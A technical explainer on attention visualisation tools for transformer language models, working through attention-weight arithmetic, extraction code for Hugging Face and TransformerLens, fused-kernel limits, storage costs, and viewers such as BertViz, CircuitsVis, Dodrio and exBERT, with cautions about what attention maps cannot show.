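# Attention visualisation tools for transformer language models, and how far they show what each head contributes

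## What an attention map plots

Attention visualisation tools plot where each attention head in a transformer language model reads from in a given text. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. For each pair of positions, a head computes an attention weight from 0 to 1, and the tools display these weights as heatmaps or as lines of varying thickness.

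Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) plotted attention maps from their own models in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, and remarked that many heads seemed to track the syntax and meaning of sentences. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, presented BertViz, an open-source tool for browsing attention by head, by layer or across a whole model. BERT-Large, a model from that period, has 24 layers of 16 heads and so produces 384 separate patterns for every input. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 36 layers of 64 heads, or 2,304 heads in total. Vig also cautioned that attention might have limited value for explaining an individual prediction. This is because of what a head does with its attention weights after computing them.

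### From text to logits

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. In the gpt-oss models it has 2,880 entries. Each layer contains an attention block, made up of heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward block, which processes every position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the two steps of layer $l$ as

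$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention and feed-forward steps both add their output to the residual stream, so a component can erase something from the stream only by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports hints that some heads and neurons do this. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so information moves from one token to another only through attention.

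After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for token $y$, written $u_y$, is that token's unembedding direction. Its dot product with the final residual stream is the token's logit, the raw score of $y$ as a possible next token:

$$\text{logit}(y) = u_y \cdot x^{\text{final}}.$$

A last function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so a single head's output can push on some two hundred thousand scores at once, raising some and lowering others. Because the stream is a sum, one can split a logit into the amounts that the components wrote straight to it, a calculation that goes by the name of direct logit attribution. (Real models also rescale the stream before each block reads it. Both Elhage and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues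 leave this out of their main equations.)

### How a head computes its weights

At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get three shorter vectors called the query, key and value. How well two positions match depends on the query from the destination token, which is the position that reads, and the key from the source token, which is the position it reads from. The source token also supplies the value, which carries the content that the head will copy.

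For destination $i$ and source $j$ the head first computes a score,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The division is there for the sake of training. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish. Content is not the only thing that enters the score. Most recent models use rotary position embeddings, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, apply position information directly to the queries and keys and not to the residual stream, so a head can prefer a nearby token or one at a fixed distance.

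Next comes the causal mask. A model that generates text from left to right must not read tokens that come later, so it sets their scores to minus infinity. The softmax then turns the remaining scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

No weight can be negative, because the exponential of any finite number is positive and the exponential of minus infinity is zero. The denominator is the sum of all the numerators for a destination, so the weights for that destination add up to one.

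Suppose a text has three tokens: a start token, which many models place before every input, then "John", then "Smith". At the position of "Smith", one head gives the three tokens scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are roughly 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10. Dividing each by this sum gives attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Subtracting 3 from every score makes all three negative, but the exponentials shrink by a common factor that cancels, so the weights are still 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A weight therefore gives a source token's share of the attention at one destination, not how well it matched in absolute terms. A bright cell may only mean that the alternatives were worse. Comparing rows is risky for the same reason. Elhage and colleagues point out that the scores behind the weights are not comparable between different queries, and that nobody has a clearly right way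 to normalise them.

A head's attention weights at each position must sum to one, even when the head has no useful information to draw from any token. In that case the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much attention while adding little to the output.

In some newer models, the weights in a row need not sum to one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each head a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which lets the head attend to no token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes this as a "skip" option with no value vector, and according to *Heads of Security* (2026) the model discards the share that goes to the bias without rescaling the other weights. If the head in the example had such a bias, with an exponential of 10, the denominator would be 20 and the weights would be 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, which sum to 0.5. A plot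 that rescaled the row to sum to one would hide that half of the attention went to the bias. Sigmoid attention, a variant that Oskin mentions in *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), does not normalise across the row at all. The weights stay non-negative in both designs.

### The same numbers as a heatmap and as lines

The full table of one head's weights on one text is its attention pattern, and an attention map is a drawing of that table. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the reference notebook of a widely used interpretability library, a 33-token sentence goes through GPT-2 Small, and the first layer's twelve heads yield twelve grids of 33 by 33. Rows stand for destination tokens, columns for source tokens. The causal mask leaves everything above the diagonal at zero, so each grid is a lower triangle. (BERT reads in both directions and fills the whole square.)

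In the invented example the grid has three rows. The first has no freedom, since the start token can read only itself and must do so with weight 1. The last row is the one for "Smith":

```
                        source token
destination     start      John       Smith
Smith           ▓▓▓▓▓      ▒▒▒▒▒      ░░░░░
                0.7        0.2        0.1
```

Only the rows have to sum to 1. If all three destinations attend mostly to the start token, its column could add up to nearly 3. Maps of long texts often have a dark first column.

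BertViz draws the same weights as lines. In its attention-head view Vig puts the reading tokens on the left and the tokens they read on the right, with a colour for each head and a heavier line for a larger weight:

```
destination                  source

                ━━━━━━━━━━━  start    0.7
Smith           ───────────  John     0.2
                ┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄  Smith    0.1
```

The two formats contain exactly the same information, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. The lines are easier to over-interpret, though. A thick line from "Smith" to the start token looks like a strong influence of one on the other, but the calculation up to this point has not involved the model's output.

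Recent architectures also make attention maps harder to interpret. In gpt-oss, every other layer restricts its heads to a band of 128 tokens, so a blank region further back in those layers reflects the design rather than the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes attention layers that first merge the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry. In one type of layer, each query then reads only a few selected merged entries, together with a short window of recent unmerged ones. Most columns in a map of such a layer would represent a block of tokens, with no separate weight for each token. The model also widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and mixes them between layers, so the additions given above describe it only loosely.

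### Where a head reads and what it writes

With the weights in hand, the head takes a weighted sum of the value vectors and passes it through an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

For "Smith", the head's output is $0.7\,W_O v_{\text{start}} + 0.2\,W_O v_{\text{John}} + 0.1\,W_O v_{\text{Smith}}$. An attention map displays only the weights, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It leaves out the value vectors, which can have any length and point in any direction.

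Each attention head in a layer adds its own vector to the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues instead described the layer as concatenating the outputs of all its heads and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the matrix can be split into one block per head, and the product is then the sum of each head's output multiplied by its own block.

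The arithmetic inside a head can be split into two parts, the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit is the combined matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. It takes the residual streams at two positions and produces the score between them, which determines where the head reads. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes after reading. This matrix is as wide and as tall as the residual stream, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that its rank is only the head dimension. In gpt-oss that means at most 64 independent directions out of 2,880, so a head reads only a small part of the information at its source tokens.

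The choice of where a head reads can be separated from the rest of its computation. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment that runs a model twice, first to record every head's attention pattern and then with those patterns held fixed. In the attention-only models they studied, with normalisation set aside, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the non-linearity lies in computing the attention patterns.

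Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors in their one-layer models caused by the separation of the QK and OV circuits. Suppose a head helps the model complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". At both "in" and "at", the QK circuit picks out the earlier "keep". The OV circuit receives only "keep", not the word attending to it, so it writes the same thing in both places. The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. An attention map would not reveal this error, because attending to "keep" looks sensible in both cases.

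*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which the maps mislead about which head matters. Its example has two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a passage when the correct answer to the question is "Yuki". The first head gives the phrase a weight of 0.30, but its output is at right angles to the unembedding direction of "Yuki", so it barely changes that logit. The second gives the phrase a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3 to the logit. Anyone choosing by line thickness would pick the wrong head. Gema and colleagues also prove that two existing methods for ranking heads by attention must give equal scores to any two heads with identical patterns, even if their output matrices differ. The same limit applies to a reader looking at a plot, because it shows the same numbers. Such pairs need not be unusual.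 In gpt-oss, 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so each group of eight heads copies from identical value vectors, and the heads within it differ only in their queries and their blocks of the output matrix.

The OV half is harder to plot directly, because a value vector is a dense list of numbers whose individual entries need not correspond to anything nameable. Oskin decoded the outputs of heads in a conventional 12-layer model into vocabulary tokens, at a point where the model continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The heads promoted incoherent tokens, with "worst" beyond rank 44,000, while some of the feed-forward units decoded into recognisable concepts such as superlatives. This was a single prompt in a small model, and heads that copy a token outright are easier to decode. Still, the result helps to explain why the tools developed around the QK half,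 whose pattern is already a table of positions and can be drawn without decoding.

For the head at "Smith", the map shows attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three tokens. It does not show whether each token, through this head, raised or lowered the logit of a given next token or had no effect on it, nor how large any effect was.

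## Getting the attention weights out of a model

Attention weights are computed as a model runs, so extracting them requires a copy of the model. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text. To check a closed model's answers, *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) passes the question and answer through a small open model. The resulting attention weights describe how the small model processes the answer, which may differ from how the closed model produced it.

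With an open model the procedure is short. A tokeniser turns the text into token numbers, the model processes them in one pass, and the library returns one array of attention weights per layer. In Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for open models, the code for GPT-2 Small is:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
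tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager")

inputs = tokenizer("John Smith", return_tensors="pt")
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)

labels = tokenizer.convert_ids_to_tokens(inputs["input_ids"][0])
print(out.attentions[0].shape)          # first layer: (1, 12, length, length)
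print(out.attentions[0].sum(dim=-1))    # row sums, all close to 1
```

Hugging Face's *Model outputs* gives the four dimensions of each array as batch, heads, length and length. The third dimension is the destination and the fourth is the source. A quick way to check the extraction is to see whether the values above the diagonal are zero and each row sums to about 1.

The row sums are only approximate because many models run in bfloat16, a number format with about three significant decimal digits. Volodichev and colleagues measured a mean error of 0.002 in the share of attention going to the prompt when the software rounded each weight to bfloat16 before adding the weights. Rounding can therefore explain a row that sums to 0.998, but not one that sums to 0.5.

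When a model generates text, it computes only the newest token's row of attention weights at each step, and the library returns these rows separately. It is easier to let the model finish and then run the whole text through it once. This gives the same weights, apart from rounding, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier rows.

### Why fast implementations have no matrix to return

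The argument `attn_implementation="eager"` in the code selects the basic attention computation, which builds the full matrix of weights. The Transformers library normally uses a faster PyTorch function called SDPA. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several such implementations and treats the weights as an optional return value of an attention function.

A GPU has a small, fast memory on the chip and a much larger, slower main memory. Fast versions of attention save time by reading and writing main memory less. Basic attention writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes out the weights, then reads those back to multiply them by the value vectors. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combines these steps into one GPU program, called a fused kernel, that works through the text in blocks.

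The head at "Smith" shows how this is possible. Its three scores have exponentials of 7, 2 and 1. Suppose each block holds one token:

| After reading | Running sum | Running output | Start token's share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 7 | $7v_{\text{start}}$ | 1.00 |
| John | 9 | $7v_{\text{start}} + 2v_{\text{John}}$ | 0.78 |
| Smith | 10 | $7v_{\text{start}} + 2v_{\text{John}} + 1v_{\text{Smith}}$ | 0.70 |

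Dividing the last running output by 10 gives exactly the weighted sum that basic attention would give. But the kernel learns the denominator only after the last block, and by then it has already added the earlier exponentials into the output and discarded them. The weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 never exist together in memory. (Real kernels also subtract the largest score seen so far, to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

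On GPT-2 Medium with texts of 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues' fused attention cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time for a forward and backward pass of attention from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though it does more arithmetic than the basic implementation. Switching back to the basic implementation loses both reductions.

Building the full attention matrix causes little difficulty for short prompts. On texts of up to about 1,000 tokens, Volodichev and colleagues needed 1.19 milliseconds per layer to build the matrix and compute their statistics from it, compared with 1.26 milliseconds for their fused method. Memory becomes a problem with longer texts. They calculate that keeping every layer's attention weights for Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, would take 152 GiB at 8,400 tokens, more than their 94 GB GPU could hold.

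Choosing the basic implementation explicitly is safest, because asking for attentions under SDPA has, depending on the version, raised an error or made the library fall back to the slower code. The fallback has also had a masking bug when users requested the weights, which Hugging Face's developers fixed in a code change titled *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True*. They applied the fix to several other models that had copied the same code, and added tests that the two implementations give matching outputs. Comparing the logits with and without `output_attentions` is a quick way to run the same check on a new model.

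### Caching and recomputing

A second way to get the weights is to use TransformerLens. Its `run_with_cache` function saves the model's intermediate values from one pass, including each layer's attention pattern as an array indexed by head, destination position and source position. It also saves the value vectors, which are needed to calculate a head's output. Saving everything takes a lot of memory on long texts, so the `names_filter` argument selects what to store, and `stop_at_layer` ends the pass early when only the first layers are needed.

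This convenience makes TransformerLens slow compared with software built to serve many users. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, timed a simple intervention on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. TransformerLens increased the wait between generated tokens by 443% compared with an optimised server, and NNsight, a similar library, increased it by 154%. These delays are tolerable for a researcher studying a few prompts.

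The third route leaves the fused kernel in place and recomputes weights afterwards. FlashAttention stores one number per row, the logarithm of the softmax denominator, because training needs it. With that number and the stored queries and keys, any single weight is

$$A_{ij} = e^{\,s_{ij} - \text{LSE}_i}, \qquad \text{LSE}_i = \log \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}.$$

At "Smith" the stored number is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, and the weight on the start token is $e^{1.95-2.30} \approx 0.70$. The calculation must use the queries and keys that the kernel received, after rotary position embeddings and any normalisation the model applies to them. Getting them takes some programming because, according to BertViz's documentation, the Hugging Face interface does not return query and key vectors. This is why BertViz's own view of them works only with three specially modified models.

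Blum and colleagues found that recomputing every weight still lengthened the wait between tokens by 22.7% on texts of 16,000 tokens, while their modified kernel, FlashInspect, lengthened it by 4.9%. FlashInspect saves only weights above a chosen threshold. This works because a token's share can only fall as the kernel reads further. With a threshold of 0.21, the kernel would provisionally keep "John" at 2/9, or 0.22, then discard it when its final weight came out at 0.20. It would never keep "Smith", whose share is 0.10 when the kernel reaches it.

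A summary of each row is enough to answer some questions. It might be the row's largest weight or its entropy, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention. Volodichev and colleagues compute these summaries inside the kernel. Computing these summaries, along with several statistics that take more computation, adds 16% to the running time of Qwen3-8B at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000.

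### How much space the weights take

The number of weights is layers × heads × length². GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 12 × 12 × 1,000² = 144 million weights. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so a text of 100,000 tokens produces 36 × 64 × 100,000², or about 23 trillion. A text of that length is within the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GptOss* documentation.

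| What to store | GPT-2 Small, 1,000 tokens | gpt-oss-120b, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, 2 bytes each | 288 MB | 46 TB |
| Queries, keys and one log-sum per row | 37 MB | 34 GB |
| Ten largest weights per row, with positions | 9 MB | 14 GB |

The causal mask makes almost half of the full matrix zero, and half of the gpt-oss layers attend to only a 128-token window. Even without the resulting zeros, the weights take up about 11.5 TB. A single head's full grid at this length has ten billion cells, over a thousand times as many as a 4K monitor has pixels, so nobody could look at it whole. It makes more sense to store the queries and keys and compute the rows or regions of interest on demand.

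Sparse storage keeps only the largest entries and their positions. The file format of Anthropic's *headvis*, a viewer for attention heads, numbers the cells of the grid as destination × length + source, counting from zero. In the last row of the "John Smith" example, the three cells are numbers 6, 7 and 8. Keeping the top two means saving the positions 6 and 7 with the weights 0.7 and 0.2. (For very long texts it is more compact to save a source position within each row, as the table assumes, because a cell number can exceed what 32 bits can hold.)

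Storing only the weights at or above a threshold also works, and it limits how many are stored. A row sums to at most 1, so it can hold no more than 100 weights of 0.01 or above, however long the text is. But both methods lose track of heads that spread their attention thinly. If a head attends equally to 100,000 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.00001, so a threshold of 0.01 leaves the row empty and a top-ten list shows ten arbitrary tokens. Saving one extra number per row, the total of the discarded weights, makes such heads easy to spot.

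### Models without an ordinary attention matrix

In some recent models, including gpt-oss and Qwen3-8B, groups of query heads share keys and values. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, says this also reduces the data a fused kernel has to move. Each query head still computes its own attention pattern. Anyone recomputing weights for gpt-oss has to pair query heads 0 to 7 with the first set of keys, 8 to 15 with the second, and so on. A wrong pairing can still produce a plausible map if the code applies a fresh softmax to each row. Using the stored log-sum instead would usually expose the mistake, because the rows would no longer sum correctly.

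With sliding-window attention, the basic implementation returns a full-sized grid of weights with zeros outside the window, but code that recomputes the weights has to apply the window itself. Hugging Face warns that if a user adds a custom attention function without registering a matching mask function, the library passes no mask, and the causal and window limits can silently disappear.

The row-sum check is different for gpt-oss because its softmax includes a learned bias. The documented output has one column per token and none for the bias, so each row sums to 1 minus the bias's share. Hugging Face's documentation says that SDPA cannot run these models because the bias has to enter before the softmax. With the FlexAttention backend, the library corrects for the bias afterwards, using the log-sum that the kernel returns. Recomputed weights need the same correction. With the bias from the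 earlier example, the log-sum at "Smith" rises from $\log 10$ to $\log 20$, or about 3.00, so the start token's weight is 0.35.

Linear attention goes further and removes the softmax. In its simplest form, the layer keeps a table $S$ of fixed size, adds each new token to it, and reads from it with the current query:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\,v_i^{\top}, \qquad o_i = S_i^{\top}\phi(q_i),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function applied to queries and keys. The tokens are already mixed together in $S$ when the query reads it, so the layer never computes a row of weights. Expanding the sum does give a coefficient $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$ for each pair of tokens, but the coefficients need not sum to 1, and for some choices of $\phi$ they can be negative. They are not attention weights, and a colour scale running from 0 to 1 would misrepresent them. MiniMax-Text-01, an open model from 2025, mixes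 linear layers with softmax layers, so attention maps can cover only part of it.

### Common mistakes

TransformerLens adds a start token to GPT-2 inputs by default, while the Hugging Face tokeniser for the same model does not, so the TransformerLens attention grid has an extra row and column. The remaining weights also differ, because many heads use the first token as an attention sink. mlxterp's *Attention Visualization Guide* reports a head in Llama-3.2-1B that scores 0.999 out of 1 for attending to the first token. Without a start token, a first word such as "John" can become the sink and look important in the map.

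Running texts of different lengths together requires filling up the shorter ones with padding tokens, which the mask has to exclude. The simplest remedy is to run one text at a time. Hugging Face's documentation illustrates another mistake people can make when they build masks by hand. The basic implementation adds the mask to the scores, so a blocked position needs minus infinity, and a mask of ones and zeros blocks nothing. In the first layer, the last row of the grid is still correct, because every score in it rises by 1 and the softmax cancels the change. The error appears in the earlier rows, as weights above the diagonal.

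Swapping the axes of an attention grid causes no error message, because the grid is square. Labels don't reliably identify the axes either, since mlxterp calls the query positions "source" and the key positions "target", while TransformerLens uses "source" for the keys. In a causal model, the source axis, as this report uses the term, is the one along which the weights sum to 1, and a transposed grid has its zeros below the diagonal.

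A tokeniser may split "Smith" into "Sm" and "ith", so labels made by splitting the text at spaces won't line up with the grid. Labels should come from the token IDs, as in the code above. To show whole words, add up the columns of each word's pieces and average their rows, which keeps the row sums unchanged. Some plotting libraries may merge rows with the same label when a word is repeated. The TransformerLens notebook avoids this by adding each token's position to its label.

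## Choosing a library and a view for one prompt

The common viewers all start from a table of attention weights and a list of token labels, but they differ in how much of the table they draw at once. Someone who wants to see which tokens "Smith" attends to in one layer needs a different view from someone deciding which of 144 heads to examine. Explaining why a head gives one token more weight than another requires the queries and keys, which the table doesn't include. The tools below mostly handle one text at a time. HeadVis, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, and *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) are for studying how heads behave across many texts.

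### Lines between tokens

In 2017 Llion Jones, a co-author of the original transformer paper, wrote a viewer for multi-head attention that shipped with *Tensor2Tensor*, Google Brain's library of models and datasets. Jones designed it for transformers with one stack of layers for an input sentence and another for an output sentence, as in translation, so it can show attention within the input, within the output, or from the output to the input. It gives each head a colour and overlays the lines of all the selected heads in a layer. A strip of colours at each word shows how the attention for that word is distributed across the heads.

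BertViz's head view follows this design closely, adapted to models such as BERT and GPT-2 that have only one stack of layers. With the variables from the extraction code above, the call is one line:

```python
from bertviz import head_view

head_view(out.attentions, labels)
```

In a notebook, this displays the text in two columns joined by lines, like the earlier drawing for "Smith". The controls at the top select a layer and switch heads on or off, and selecting a token shows only that token's lines. Adding `layer=2, heads=[3, 5]` opens the view on heads 3 and 5 of layer 2, counting from zero. For models that take a pair of sentences, `sentence_b_start` adds a filter that can, for example, show only the attention from the first sentence to the second. With `html_action="return"`, the function returns an HTML object to save as a web page instead of displaying the plot.

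The head view is best for seeing which tokens a given token attends to in one layer, and whether the heads in that layer differ. Using the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", Vig found one GPT-2 head in which every word attends to the word before it, and another that spreads its attention roughly evenly over the earlier words. Displaying all the heads in a layer overlays twelve such patterns, so it helps to view one or two heads at a time.

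Vig's first use case for the tool, in 2019, was looking for bias. Vig gave GPT-2 Small the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same prompt ending in "He" instead. After "She", the model's continuation implied that the nurse was speaking. After "He", it wrote "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which implies that "He" was the doctor. Vig then found a head whose attention lines resembled pronoun resolution, with "She" attending strongly to "nurse" and "He" attending more to "doctor".

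An earlier version of the paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019), concluded from this that perceived gender heavily influences the model. The later version is sensibly more cautious and calls the head a source of potential bias. The continuations are evidence of a gendered association in the model's behaviour, at least on this prompt, but the lines show only that one head's attention changes with the pronoun. Vig did not test whether removing the head would change the continuations. For questions about how the input affects a prediction, BertViz's documentation recommends saliency methods, which estimate how much each input token matters to the output.

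### Every head on one page

When it is not clear which layer to open, BertViz's model view draws all of them:

```python
from bertviz import model_view

model_view(out.attentions, labels)
```

The result is a grid of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head, so GPT-2 Small gives a 12-by-12 grid. Each thumbnail shows the line drawing without the words, and clicking on it enlarges the drawing and brings the words back. Only the overall shape is visible at thumbnail size, but that is enough to spot heads that look alike or one that looks different from the rest.

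Vig's second use case was locating heads that matter for a task. A model has to compare two sentences to judge whether they are paraphrases, so heads that connect one sentence to the other are natural candidates. These heads are easy to recognise in the model view because their lines cross. Both columns list the first sentence above the second, so lines from the first sentence slope down and lines from the second slope up. Vig picked out head 0 of layer 3 in BERT by this cross-hatch shape. Looking for the shape narrows the search to a few candidates, but the shape alone does not show that BERT uses the head to detect paraphrases.

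The earlier paper used the same view on GPT-2 and found that many heads put all their attention on the first token. Vig interpreted this as a null pattern, which a head produces when the text lacks the feature it detects, and suggested that models might benefit from a dedicated null position. The learned bias in gpt-oss now serves much the same purpose.

The model view becomes slow on long texts because it draws so many lines, and in Google's hosted notebooks it can disconnect the session. For a text of 500 tokens, the causal mask leaves 125,250 pairs per head, or about 18 million lines for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. Passing `include_layers=[5, 6]` reduces this to 3 million, and `include_heads` cuts it further. Using a short prompt that still produces the behaviour of interest is usually better.

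### Why a head reads where it does

BertViz's neuron view shows the query and key vectors used to compute the attention weights. A "neuron" here is one entry in such a vector. When the user picks a destination token, the view shows its query, the key of every source token, the products of their matching entries, the sum of those products, and the final weight. Positive values are blue and negative values are orange, with stronger colour for larger magnitudes.

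Suppose the head in the "John Smith" example had vectors of only four entries, so that the square root in the score formula is 2. The products at "Smith" might be:

| Source token | Products of matching entries | Sum | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 3.0, 0.6, 0.0, 0.3 | 3.90 | 1.95 | 0.7 |
| John | 1.8, −0.6, 0.0, 0.18 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Smith | −0.4, 0.5, 0.0, −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.1 |

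Most of the change in the score comes from the first entry, which falls from 3.0 to 1.8 to −0.4 down the table while the others change much less. In the neuron view this would appear as a column going from dark blue through lighter blue to faint orange. An orange cell marks a negative entry, which lowers the score, so the head reads less from that token. It doesn't show whether the head then raises or lowers a particular logit.

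For the third use case, linking neurons to behaviour, Vig applied this view to head 10 of layer 1 in GPT-2, whose attention fades with distance. The queries were nearly the same for every token except the first, so the pattern hardly depended on the words. A few entries, whose products shrank as the distance grew, seemed to account for most of the fading. Vig proposed that editing those entries could make a model attend further back, for example for scientific text, or less far for a children's story, but did not test this.

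The neuron view needs one of BertViz's three modified models, which are versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). The call therefore takes a model and a text, and no attention array:

```python
from bertviz.transformers_neuron_view import BertModel, BertTokenizer
from bertviz.neuron_view import show

model = BertModel.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased", output_attentions=True)
tokenizer = BertTokenizer.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased", do_lower_case=True)
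show(model, "bert", tokenizer, "The cat sat on the mat", layer=2, head=0)
```

For any other model, the same table takes a few lines of code once the queries and keys are available. TransformerLens caches both.

### Heatmaps with hover

Lines become hard to follow beyond a few dozen tokens, while a grid keeps each weight in its own cell. Anthropic's *PySvelte*, from 2021, was a library for building web graphics from Python, and its example component, AttentionMulti, displayed the attention patterns of several heads. Anthropic published the code as a demonstration, with a warning in capitals that it was totally unsupported. Alan Cooney then based CircuitsVis on it. This is the viewer that TransformerLens uses in its main notebook:

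```python
import circuitsvis as cv
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
text = "John Smith"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(text, remove_batch_dim=True)
cv.attention.attention_patterns(
    tokens=model.to_str_tokens(text),
    attention=cache["pattern", 0, "attn"],   # layer 0
)
```

The view shows a large grid at the top left, a small grid for each of the layer's twelve heads, and the text. Hovering over a head or a token shows its attention, and clicking keeps it selected when the mouse moves away. Dark cells are large weights, white cells are small ones, and grey cells are positions the causal mask excludes. Each grid here is three by three because TransformerLens has added a start token.

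CircuitsVis does not need TransformerLens. It takes any array indexed by head, destination and source, so the Hugging Face output works once an index removes the batch dimension:

```python
cv.attention.attention_patterns(tokens=labels, attention=out.attentions[0][0])
```

The first zero selects the layer, and the second selects the text within the batch. A newer library, COAI Research's *attention visualization*, has a similar interface, with thumbnails that preview on hover and lock on click. It can also save the result as a standalone web page.

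Heatmaps with hover are good for checking a guess about a particular head. A 2023 tutorial, *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, uses CircuitsVis this way. Its prompt is "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", which a small two-layer model tends to continue with "Hart". Before plotting anything, the tutorial runs the model on variants of the prompt with other names and copies one head's output at a time from those runs into the original run. The heads worth looking at are those whose replacement changes the prediction. The tutorial then plots the attention patterns, and head 6 of the second layer attends to the surname as expected. Head 1 in the same layer had also affected the prediction, but the author did not recognise its pattern, so someone who had started from the maps might well have overlooked it.

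### Grammar labels and per-token summaries

Some tools add information that the attention weights do not contain. *DODRIO* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) draws each head of BERT as a circle and colours it by how well its attention matches the grammar or the meaning of the text. For grammar, it takes the token that each word attends to most and checks whether a parser (a program that marks grammatical links such as verb to object) links the same two words. It measures how often the parser's link matches for each kind of link and keeps the head's highest rate. For meaning, it compares the attention each token receives with a score for the token's sentiment or its importance to the prediction. Blue means a closer match to grammar, red a closer match to meaning, and darker shades a stronger match.

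The colours help users decide where to look first. Hovering over a word shows its grammatical links beside its attention. When examining a film review, Wang and colleagues used a red circle to find head 7 of layer 1, where "it" attends strongly to "film", the word it refers to.

A head's attention can match grammatical links because of word position alone. In English, "the" usually comes shortly before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next word would match many of those links without tracking grammar. Keeping only the best result across all link types makes such matches more likely.

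The size of the circles also needs careful interpretation. By default, it depends on the largest attention weight in the head's pattern, averaged over texts, which Wang and colleagues call importance. They found circles of equal size throughout DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and concluded that all its heads are important. But a head that puts nearly all its attention on an attention sink would also score close to the maximum. Dodrio also offers a gradient-based measure, which at least involves the model's output.

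exBERT looks for similar cases elsewhere. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *EXBERT*, combine a line view with a search through a corpus, *The Wizard of Oz* in their examples, in which every word has grammatical labels. The user picks a token and some heads, and exBERT finds the 50 places in the corpus where those heads' outputs are most similar. Histograms then summarise the labels at those places. The search compares the heads' weighted sums of value vectors, so it takes in some of what the heads carry as well as where they read.

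In one example, Hoover and colleagues masked "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". A search using all the heads of layer 5 returned 50 matches, mostly verbs, and in 18 of them the attention pointed to the verb's direct object. No single head in the layer specialised in direct objects, but heads 6 and 9 together picked them out, with some confusion. In another example, head 0 of layer 2 attended to the following word in all 50 matches. A line drawing of one sentence could have suggested that pattern, but not shown that it held in others.

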